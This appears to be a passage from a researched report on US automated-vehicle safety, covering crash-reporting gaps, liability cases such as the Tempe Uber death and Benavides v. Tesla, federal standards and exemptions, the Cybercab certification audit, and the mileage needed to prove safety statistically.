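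Even after a company learns of a crash, data about it may be missing. No federal rule requires a car to record whether its Level 2 system was on. In San Antonio, the car's main BlueCruise computer failed to record the crash, and in Philadelphia, the other car's computer kept only the last two seconds before impact. The NTSB found that without Ford's help, neither its own investigators nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was in use. The Department of Transportation had planned to propose a rule on such recording but dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB has now asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to record when the system was on, what alerts it gave and whether it had a fault.

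### Failures that are not crashes

The order also leaves out dangerous behaviour that does not end in a collision. Waymo knew of no collisions linked to the software fault that sent its cars past stopped school buses, so the order did not require it to report those incidents. The order also does not require a report when a robotaxi blocks a fire engine without touching it.

Some commenters on the 2026 request wanted companies to report near misses. NHTSA refused because of the extra work. A general duty to report them would be hard to define, since a car brakes to avoid something many times a day. A short list of specific events, such as passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed lane, would be much easier to apply. California's utilities commission already collects reports of citations and stoppages from robotaxi companies, so this kind of reporting is feasible.

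### Counts without miles

The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive with the system on. Without those figures, crash counts cannot show which system is safer.

Suppose one company reports 80 crashes in 200 million miles and another reports 10 crashes in 5 million miles. The first has 0.4 crashes per million miles and the second has 2, so the second company's rate is five times as high even though it reported one-eighth as many crashes. If the second company also hears about only half of its crashes, its true rate is 4 per million miles, ten times the first company's.

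The same problem affects trends over time. Tesla's monthly count of reported crashes rose from 135 in March 2026 to a record 236 in July, according to Lambert. The reporting rules did not change in those months, but the increase could still reflect more driving. If Tesla owners drove 75 percent more miles with the systems on, the crash rate stayed the same. Comparisons over longer periods are even harder because the 2025 amendment removed some crashes from the count.

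Even with mileage data, some comparisons would still be unfair. Driving a million miles on motorways is easier than driving a million in a city, and a robotaxi company must report minor bumps that a Level 2 carmaker need not. On its web page for the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA warns that the counts are not adjusted for any of these factors.

In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to collect the miles driven with these systems on. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the crash figures are of limited use without mileage, though it did not offer to supply it. NHTSA says that collecting mileage would change the focus of the order and add to the burden, and that it can request the figure during an investigation. The objection about focus is fair if the order's only purpose is to find defects. The objection about burden is weak for companies whose cars already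 send them this data, since they would only have to report one number a month.

Companies have been legally required to report serious crashes since 2021, and NHTSA has used the reports to find defects. But the requirement is temporary, and its paperwork approval is in doubt. The reports also lack complete crash counts and mileage, so we cannot tell from them whether crashes have become rarer.

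## Who has paid when an automated vehicle caused harm?

Reporting a crash to NHTSA does not compensate the people hurt in it. In 2016 the Department of Transportation left it to the states to decide who pays, and most states relied on their existing law. Courts have since handled the question case by case, though the parties have usually settled before a jury reached a verdict.

### Three routes to responsibility

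An injured person can sue for negligence or product liability, and a prosecutor can bring criminal charges.

| Route | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | What automation makes hard |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone owed the victim reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the harm | The careless decision may be one that an engineer made years earlier |
| Product liability | The product had a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings, and the defect caused the harm | The fault may appear only in rare situations, and the company holds most of the evidence |
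| Criminal law | A particular person or company committed an offence, usually with a guilty state of mind such as recklessness | Many people each contribute a little to how the system behaves |

In the first two, the claimant only has to show that the case is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

Product liability does not depend on whether anyone was careless. Florida's courts, for instance, use two tests for defective design, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe.

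These tests make a lawsuit expensive. Someone suing a human driver who ran a stop sign may need little more than a witness, but suing the carmaker over the same crash requires engineers to explain what the software perceived and what a better design would have done. When a person and a system share the driving, the carmaker will also blame the driver, often with good reason.

### The death in Tempe

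On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system was approaching at 45 miles per hour. Rafaela Vasquez was its safety driver.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was then roughly 370 feet away, far enough to stop at the speed it was travelling. But the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It repeatedly changed its classification of her and disregarded her earlier movements each time, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had not programmed it to recognise jaywalkers.

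By the time the software determined that a crash was imminent, it could no longer avoid one within the braking limits Uber had set. Uber had designed it not to brake hard in that situation, even to soften the impact, and relied on the safety driver instead. The company had also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, so the driver was the only backup. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

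The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

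Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney announced that she had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

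### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this kind of outcome before the Tempe crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame despite having had little control over how it behaved, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

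Much of the Tempe case fits this pattern. Vasquez did not decide how the software would classify pedestrians or switch off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Uber had also cut the crew in its test cars from two people to one. It had given her a job that people predictably do badly, and the NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the problem already familiar from Autopilot.

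The driver's one task was to watch the road, but she was looking at a screen. Police concluded that she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers replied that she was only listening to the show and had been checking work messages. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Vasquez was not a scapegoat, since she could have braked at any moment, but that does not explain why she alone faced charges. Criminal law is much better at judging one person's conduct on one night than a series of design and staffing decisions that several managers made over months. Prosecutors can apply the law correctly, and the only person convicted can still be the one who had the least power over the system.

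### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot along an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, but McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

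The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) shows strong evidence against both the driver and the company, much of it undisputed. McGee knew that he was responsible for stopping at signs. He admitted that if he had looked up, he would have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds away at his speed. Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, but the company let them switch it on elsewhere. In the three months McGee had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts" against him for inattention. He frequently pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and continued using Autopilot. Tesla had a record of this but did not significantly restrict his use.

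Judge Beth Bloom let claims of defective design and failure to warn go to trial. She held that McGee's admitted fault did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

The plaintiffs had spent years trying to find out what the car had detected. Moments after the crash, the car had sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of its camera data and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data. In 2024 a hacker working with the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer, according to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on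 purpose, but she made the company reimburse the cost of retrieving it.

The snapshot helped both sides. It showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet without warning McGee of either. But a car traveling at 62 miles per hour covers 170 feet in less than two seconds, and an attentive driver would have seen the junction long before. One of the plaintiffs' own experts never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have activated. The better argument against Tesla was that it had already let a driver with McGee's record use Autopilot on a road the system was not meant for.

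In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla's share was $23.1 million. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Tesla also owed Benavides's estate $19.5 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than cover a victim's losses. The total came to about $243 million. McGee had already settled.

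Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". It also complained that evidence about the missing data and about Elon Musk's public promises had inflamed the jury. Bloom refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

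Judging by the trial evidence, the claim about 2019 technology is true of automatic braking, but it is less convincing for the other two features the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a camera to monitor the driver and geofencing, which stops a system from working on unsuitable roads. GM had sold a hands-free system with both since 2017. Tesla has a stronger argument against the punitive damages, because a Florida appeals court had refused to allow them in a similar Autopilot case earlier in 2025.

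The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla's appeal. If the court upholds the liability finding, they want it to cap punitive damages at three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would reduce the total award to about $170 million. The appeal appeared undecided in December 2026, more than seven years after the crash.

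### What settlements keep from the public

Tesla had won two earlier trials in California, both in 2023. Nayak (2023) reported in *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn't at fault in first lawsuit* that the second was the first trial over a death that the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot. The driver in that case had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Benavides was the first case with a victim outside the car. Blaming the driver works well against a claim from the driver, but it is less persuasive when the claimant is a bystander who never agreed to Tesla's warnings.

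Tesla has settled many of the other cases. In April 2024 it settled with the family of an Apple engineer who died while using Autopilot on his way to work, and in July 2025, shortly before the Benavides verdict, it settled over the 2019 death of a Model 3 driver. Electrek's *Tesla settles another lawsuit over Autopilot crash, 4th since losing first trial* counts a Texas case about a Model Y that hit a police vehicle as the fourth known Autopilot settlement after the verdict.

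In June 2026, Tesla settled a lawsuit over the death of Johna Story, 71, on undisclosed terms. Story had stepped out of her car on an Arizona highway in 2023 to help direct traffic around a crash in blinding sun when a Tesla using Full Self-Driving hit her at high speed. Her death prompted NHTSA's investigation of how the software performs in poor visibility, and was the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation, according to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*.

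Tesla settled another case on similar terms by early September. Genesis Mendoza Martinez had died in 2023 when his Model S, on Autopilot at about 70 miles per hour, hit a fire truck parked at an accident scene in California. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and allowed the family to sue over Musk's statements about what the system could do, according to Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*. Because the case settled, no jury will decide whether those statements led Mendoza to trust the car too much.

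Settlements spare families years of appeals and the risk of getting nothing, but confidential ones can hide more from the public than the amount paid. The Benavides trial revealed McGee's 23 strikeouts and the history of the missing data, neither of which appears in a federal crash report. Tesla also redacts the narratives in nearly all those reports, so a confidential settlement can leave outsiders with no detailed account of a fatal crash. Benavides's sister and Angulo said they had turned down a confidential offer because they wanted people to know what had happened. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement, about a quarter of what the jury later awarded.

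### When the company is also the driver

With a driverless fleet, there is no dispute about who was supposed to be watching the road. The company runs the software, usually owns the car, and either arranges insurance or covers claims itself. California requires it to be able to pay $5 million, far more than most private drivers could pay.

The woman whom a Cruise robotaxi dragged in October 2023 seems to have benefited from this. The human driver who hit her first had fled, so without the robotaxi she might have had nobody to sue. By May 2024, about seven months after the crash, Cruise had reportedly agreed to pay her between $8 million and $12 million. Comparing her case with Benavides overstates how quickly driverless fleets compensate victims, because Cruise had lost its permits over the crash and badly needed to repair its reputation.

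In January 2018 a motorcyclist sued GM after a Cruise test car collided with him in San Francisco. He accused the car itself of driving negligently, as one might accuse a human driver, and did not allege a design defect. In its reply, GM accepted that the car had to use reasonable care. The two sides settled within months, so no court ruled on whether a car itself can be negligent.

If courts accept that theory, a claimant can point to an illegal lane change without having to prove that the software was defective. If courts require proof of a defect, even a claim over a minor collision may need expert witnesses who cost more than the claim is worth. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, have proposed a statute that would hold a "computer driver" to the same duty of care as a human one and make the manufacturer liable for any breach.

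A company that operates its own fleet can also still blame somebody else. In 2025 a cyclist in San Francisco sued Waymo over injuries she suffered when a passenger opened a robotaxi's door into her path. She argued that the car had stopped where it should not have and that its system for warning passengers about cyclists had failed. The passenger was a customer, so Waymo's ownership of the fleet does not settle how responsibility should be divided between them.

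There are few claims to generalise from. A 2024 study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo counted nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. The low count is good for other road users, but two injury claims are too few to show whether injured people get paid faster or more fairly.

### Which states name a driver

Several states define the operator of a driverless car differently. Florida names the automated driving system. Georgia's definition includes the person who causes the car to travel with the system on. Texas names the system's owner, but only for traffic law.

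None of these definitions fully settles who pays. Software can't pay damages, so naming it as the operator helps an injured person only if another rule makes a company liable. Michigan, for example, requires carmakers that run certain fleets to assume liability when the automated system is at fault. Britain has gone further by making the insurer pay the victim first and recover the money from the manufacturer afterwards.

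### Did lawsuits fill the gap?

Those who think so can point out that the lawsuits required no new rules. Negligence and product liability law already covered cars, and a jury could hold Tesla partly responsible while NHTSA was still checking whether the company's recall had worked. The verdict has also strengthened other claimants' position. Don Slavik, a lawyer with several pending cases against Tesla, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the jury's message was "You did something wrong, change what you're doing", but he expected that it would take more verdicts before Tesla changed.

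The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and allied business groups call holding manufacturers liable for obvious human error an "innovation tax" and argue that it will push them to leave out features that save lives. Their example of how juries can misjudge a design is fair. A car that brakes for hazards outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it. But liability has not visibly slowed Tesla, which has continued to expand Full Self-Driving and its robotaxi service since the verdict.

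Timing is a more serious problem for anyone relying on lawsuits to make cars safer. Tesla began monitoring drivers with its cabin camera in 2021, four years before the jury considered a car without that monitoring. The 2023 recall also came before the verdict, and Missy Cummings, who testified for the plaintiffs, thought its stricter Autopilot suspensions would "probably" have prevented the crash. Pending lawsuits may have influenced both changes, but Tesla made them before it had lost a trial. It had still not geofenced Autopilot after the recall, and it does not appear to have done so in response to the verdict.

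Lawsuits are also too rare to set a general standard. Lawyers have much less reason to sue a carmaker over a broken wrist and a dented door than over a death or severe injury. In ordinary crashes involving Level 2 cars, the driver and the driver's insurer pay by default, whatever part the software played.

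## Does the United States have a safety standard for automated driving?

The United States still has no federal safety standard for automated driving. Without one, the jurors in the Benavides trial had to decide for themselves how safe Autopilot should have been. Federal standards cover an automated car's brakes, lights and airbags, and a manufacturer may not sell a car that fails them, but none covers whether the software stops at a red light or detects a pedestrian. NHTSA has been considering such a standard since 2013 and now hopes to finish it by January 2029.

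### What bound companies, and when

| Date | Federal step | What it required of companies |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Federal Automated Vehicles Policy | Nothing, since the safety letter was voluntary |
| September 2017 | Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment | Nothing |
| 2017 to 2018 | House and Senate bills | Nothing, since neither became law |
| June 2021 | Standing General Order | Crash reports |
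| March 2022 | Crash-protection standards adapted to cars without manual controls | Protection for the people inside during a crash |
| January 2025 | AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme | Nothing, and NHTSA later withdrew it |
| April 2025 | AV Framework | Nothing, since it set out the department's priorities |
| July 2026 | Exemption for Zoox | Conditions on Zoox alone |

Throughout this period, NHTSA could order a recall for unsafe driving, so companies were always subject to federal law. But only the crash-reporting order dealt with how the whole industry's cars behave on the road, and a company can comply with it fully even if its cars keep crashing.

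Congress came closest to changing this in 2017. That September the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote. The bill would have made the safety letters compulsory and barred states from regulating the design or performance of automated driving systems. It would also have let each company sell more vehicles that didn't meet every standard, raising the annual limit in stages from 2,500 to 100,000. A Senate committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, a month later. In March 2018, five Democratic senators objected that the Senate bill would override state safety rules indefinitely, even if federal ones never came. Its supporters failed to attach it to a spending bill that December, and it expired without a full Senate vote.

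The senators turned out to be right about the federal rules. If the bill had passed, states might have been unable to set conditions like those California now sets in its permits for the next eight years. But without the bill, the country also lost the compulsory safety letters, which nobody has managed to bring back.

Under AV STEP, a programme NHTSA proposed, participating companies would have let independent assessors examine their safety processes and would have reported data for NHTSA to publish. In return, they would have had a new way to obtain exemptions. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 25 June 2026. According to *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable, the agency thought its newer initiatives served its objectives better. These were the AV Framework, in which NHTSA promised to protect safety, remove unnecessary barriers and speed up commercial use, and an exemption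 programme for demonstrations and research, which it had widened to include cars built in America.

### Exemptions and Zoox

A company whose vehicle cannot meet a standard can ask NHTSA for an exemption. It must show that an exemption would be in the public interest and that it meets one of the statute's grounds, for instance that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA publishes the petition, takes comments and can attach conditions to the exemption. On most grounds, an exemption lasts up to two years and covers no more than 2,500 vehicles in any twelve months.

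Few companies obtained an exemption through this process. In 2020 NHTSA exempted a small delivery vehicle made by Nuro, which had little need for mirrors because it had no seats. General Motors petitioned in 2018 and 2022 for robotaxis without steering wheels, but withdrew both petitions before the agency decided.

On 30 July 2026, Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, received the first large exemption for carrying passengers. Its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox may put up to 2,500 of them a year into commercial service for two years, under what Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, calls a "new, adaptable oversight structure". The same package simplified the application for exemptions. It also included an interim rule that lets vehicles qualify even if the company built them before its exemption began. That rule took effect before the usual round of comments.

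The cap is a crude way to limit how many people a bad design can hurt. Driving all day, 2,500 robotaxis may cover more miles than many times as many private cars. The cap is also the same for a company with an excellent record as for one with no record.

It is also odd that the need for an exemption depends on a vehicle's equipment, not its driving. A Waymo with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals needs none, even if it drives badly. The closest federal review before release therefore goes to vehicles that lack standard equipment, and it covers their driving only because NHTSA can attach conditions to an exemption.

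### The Cybercab

Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, also has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla did not ask for an exemption. It told NHTSA that it had certified the car as meeting every applicable standard, and on 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers an estimated 1,000 cars and examines how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards were "inapplicable" to them.

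Every carmaker brings a car to market by self-certifying it, so Tesla had not invented a shortcut, as Stan (2026) notes in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. Commentators quickly contrasted Tesla with Zoox, which had asked for permission first, but Zoox had also tried self-certification, and Tesla knew the outcome. Zoox certified its vehicle in 2022, and NHTSA investigated that certification until August 2025, when the agency gave Zoox a permit for demonstrations and had the company remove its claims of compliance.

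A week after the launch, NHTSA sent Tesla a special order with 21 requests to be answered under oath. In several of them, described in Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026), NHTSA asked whether a person could drive the car with temporary controls attached, and whether Tesla had counted those controls when it certified the car. If it had, Tesla would have to explain how it could lawfully remove them, since a manufacturer may not disable equipment that a standard requires. NHTSA did not accuse Tesla of doing this in the order. It also demanded any evidence that the cars fail a standard, including tests that Tesla considers invalid.

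Tesla asked for eight more weeks to reply and got 30 days. Its public reply was one sentence, which Rivers (2026) quotes in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." NHTSA presumably has the full answer, but riders in Austin cannot find out which safety standards Tesla thinks do not apply to the cars they ride in.

NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding by early December. Meanwhile, Tesla has expanded its plans. In October, a company executive said Tesla aimed to deliver Cybercabs to a small group of customers by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026).

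### Can a standard be "inapplicable"?

A manufacturer has to certify that its vehicle meets all applicable standards. Some standards clearly do not apply, such as a school bus rule for a two-seat taxi. People disagree about who decides, and on what basis, whether a standard applies to an automated car when it covers passenger cars in general but assumes that a person is driving.

The brake standard is the hardest one for Tesla. It reads, "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control," and the Cybercab has none. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers were never meant for a car that does all the driving. That is a reasonable argument about purpose, because the brake rule makes sure that a driver can find the brake quickly, and the Cybercab has no driver.

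The standard's wording and history weaken Tesla's case. The standard applies to types of vehicle and makes no exception for those without a driver. In a February 2016 letter, NHTSA told Google, which was planning a car without pedals, that the agency could treat the software as the "driver" under some standards but could not ignore the words "foot control" in this one, so Google would need an exemption or a new rule. NHTSA repeated the point in its order to Tesla. In June 2026, the agency also proposed dropping the requirement for driverless vehicles, which would have been unnecessary if it did not apply to them. Tesla could reply that agencies sometimes amend a rule just to make it clearer, but it would still need a response to the Google letter.

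Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, says that federal standards do not require a steering wheel, though some refer to one indirectly.

If Tesla loses, it may have broken a rule that NHTSA already considers pointless for such a car. The Cybercab is probably no more dangerous without a pedal, and a pedal that a passenger could press by accident might make it more dangerous. It matters more whether a manufacturer can decide privately that a standard doesn't apply. If it can, it has little reason to apply for an exemption, which means publishing a petition, accepting conditions and stopping at 2,500 vehicles a year. Nevada alone has allowed Tesla up to 5,000 robotaxis in the first year.

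The law does, however, forbid a company to certify a vehicle if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in an important respect. An honest but mistaken reading of the standard might not violate this rule, so the outcome of the case could depend on how seriously Tesla's lawyers took the objections.

The audit does not cover how well the Cybercab drives. On 23 September, someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis, including Cybercabs, for speeding in active school zones, and attached links to three videos. NHTSA's notice, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists no crashes or injuries, and the agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. Three videos are weak evidence. But while a federal standard can stop a car from being sold because it lacks a pedal, regulators consider how fast it drives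 past a school only after someone has filmed it.

### The rules NHTSA is planning

The brake proposal is the furthest along. It would drop the requirement for a hand or foot brake control in vehicles without manual controls and adapt the existing brake tests so they can be run on driverless cars. The required stopping distances would stay the same. The comment period closed in July, and no final rule appears to have followed. NHTSA also plans to amend the standards on rear visibility, stability control and occupant protection in crashes.

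The performance standard would be new. Morrison wants to identify "behavioral competencies", meaning things an automated car must be able to do in traffic, and write a test for each. In an interview printed in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), he said a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. Officials aim to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. NHTSA has also arranged a three-year, $5 million partnership with an affiliate of SAE International to help.

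That timetable is tight. The first formal step is an advance notice, in which an agency asks for ideas before drafting a rule. NHTSA then has to publish a proposal, take comments and issue a final rule, which usually gives companies time to comply. A new administration could also drop the project, as the current one dropped AV STEP.

Good tests will be hard to write. Waymo's cars stopped for school buses and then drove on, so they would have passed a test that ended when the car stopped. The fault came from a routine software update, so NHTSA will have to decide whether a company must repeat the tests after each update. It will also have to decide how to keep engineers from tuning the software to a published list of manoeuvres. A car that handles an emergency scene correctly in ten trials can still fail once in a thousand, which would happen often across a large fleet.

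The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance for the first time since 2017. The new version is meant to cover emergency crews, remote assistance, what companies do after a crash, and safety management systems, which are a company's internal procedures for finding and controlling risks. These are sensible subjects, and companies have visibly struggled with several of them, but companies can ignore the guidance.

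### What happens to state rules

State rules on automated driving currently have little federal law to conflict with. Under the 1966 statute, once a federal standard is in force, a state may not keep a different standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance, a restriction called preemption. Because NHTSA has no standard for driving, California can demand safety cases and test miles. If NHTSA adopted a test for school buses, California probably could not require vehicles to be designed to pass a stricter one. It would still license operators and enforce traffic law, and courts would have to decide whether its permit conditions regulate a vehicle's design or its operation. Injured people could still sue, because the statute provides that meeting a standard does not by itself excuse a manufacturer from liability.

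Carmakers want the federal government to take over sooner. In a March 2025 letter, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation and other groups asked the Department of Transportation to make NHTSA the only regulator of how self-driving vehicles are built and operated, as Shepardson reports in *Automakers, Tech Industry Urge Trump to Speed Self-Driving Car Deployment*. The groups argued that inconsistent state rules put safety and public trust at risk. That complaint is fair for a company that sells the same car in fifty states, but less pressing for robotaxi companies, which open in one city at a time and already adapt their service to each.

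Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, took up much of this in a letter to Congress on 22 July 2026. He asked for higher limits on deployment, standards tailored to driverless vehicles, and a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws. He also wanted to make safety management systems and data sharing mandatory. But depending on its terms, the pilot programme could let a company avoid California's permit conditions by volunteering for federal ones that nobody has written yet. The senators had objected to much the same thing in 2018.

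Duffy hoped to put these ideas into the highway bill, the law that renews federal funding for roads and public transport every few years. According to NACo (2026), the association of county governments, the House version is the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion bill for 2027 to 2031 that the House transportation committee's leaders from both parties introduced in May. It contains what its sponsors call the country's first framework for driverless commercial vehicles, mainly trucks. Wilson (2026) reports in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that the committee passed it with one vote against from each party. Safety groups say the bill would speed the rollout of untested automated vehicles.

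The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill. APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026) records that Congress instead extended the existing law to 11 December 2026. In early December Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs one of the Senate committees responsible, wanted a further extension to September 2027, according to Planetizen's *To extend surface transit funding, senate leader suggests government bailout* (2026). The House bill will expire with this Congress in early January. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to take over the House committee, has said he will not start from scratch, so the truck provisions may well return. Representative Mullin's bill on emergency crews, which would also require NHTSA to set minimum performance standards for encounters with these crews within two years, faces the same deadline.

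### Did waiting produce better rules?

Supporters of the federal approach can argue that waiting has helped. If NHTSA had written a driving standard in 2017, it would have had to rely on evidence from small test fleets with people at the wheel. It can now draw on five years of crash reports and on documented failures at school buses, fire scenes and roadworks. The brake proposal is also fairly cautious, since it would keep the stopping distance requirement and remove only the assumption about how someone tells the car to stop.

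But officials knew much of what such a standard should cover from the start. The Department of Transportation's 2016 policy already used the term "behavioral competencies" and listed 28 of them, taken from researchers at the University of California. The list included responding to work zones and obeying a police officer who is directing traffic. Driverless cars were still struggling with both in 2026, when Waymo recalled thousands of cars that could drive into construction zones and NHTSA complained that driverless cars were interfering with police. Experience has shown how cars fail at these tasks, which will help regulators write the tests, but officials could tell without it that the tasks mattered. And the bills of 2017 stalled over state powers and liability, which more driving experience could not have settled.

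The other reading is that the government is removing barriers faster than it is adding duties, and the dates support this. NHTSA proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement on the same day it withdrew AV STEP. The easier exemption rules took effect immediately, but NHTSA has not yet issued the first formal notice for the driving standard.

Requiring parts such as a brake pedal has given NHTSA leverage over driverless cars. Zoox needed the agency's consent because its vehicle lacked required parts, and NHTSA could attach conditions to that consent. Removing a pointless requirement is harmless in itself, and it would be silly to keep a brake pedal in a driverless car only for leverage. But once NHTSA has rewritten the standards, vehicles like the Zoox and the Cybercab will need no exemption, so the conditions and the cap of 2,500 vehicles will no longer apply to them. Unless the driving standard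 is ready by then, no federal requirement will replace those limits before a car goes on sale.

For now, the second reading fits the record better. Proving safety before release is difficult, and the federal default has become to let each company judge how well its own software drives, with NHTSA stepping in when something goes wrong.

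## Are the deployed vehicles safer than human drivers?

Companies have been allowed to judge their own driving software, and the best defence of this is that their cars have turned out safer than human drivers. There is good evidence of that for only one fleet, Waymo's. Its driverless cars have far fewer crashes per mile on city streets than the average human driver there, though it is still unclear how often they are involved in fatal crashes. No other robotaxi company publishes the mileage needed for the same comparison, and Tesla's figures for its driver assistance do not support the company's claims.

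### Why road tests could not prove safety before launch

Road deaths are rare, at 1.09 per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) uses that rate to calculate how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers.

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−Fn) when F is tiny. To reach 95 percent confidence, the clean record has to be so long that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of matching it. Setting e^(−Fn) to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

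n = −ln(0.05) ÷ F = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles with its whole test fleet by the end of 2015.

This is also the easiest version of the test. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only about a one in five chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Passing shows only that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. A fleet that is 20 percent safer would have to drive about 11 billion miles, or roughly five centuries for those hundred cars, to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating it.

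Injury rates take fewer miles to test than death rates because reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. For the simplest test, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. A company could therefore collect some useful evidence about injuries with a modest fleet, but it would have to put a very large number of cars on the road to learn its death rate.

Kalra and Paddock listed other kinds of evidence, including simulation, tests of particular traffic scenarios, intensive hardware testing and limited pilot services. These can expose faults before the public encounters them, but a simulation covers only the situations that engineers thought to include. Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain at launch whatever a company did. Rather than advise governments to wait for the results, they called for rules designed from the outset to change, with pilot studies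 to produce evidence and scheduled reviews to act on it. The United States got the pilots, but the federal government never scheduled reviews of them.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

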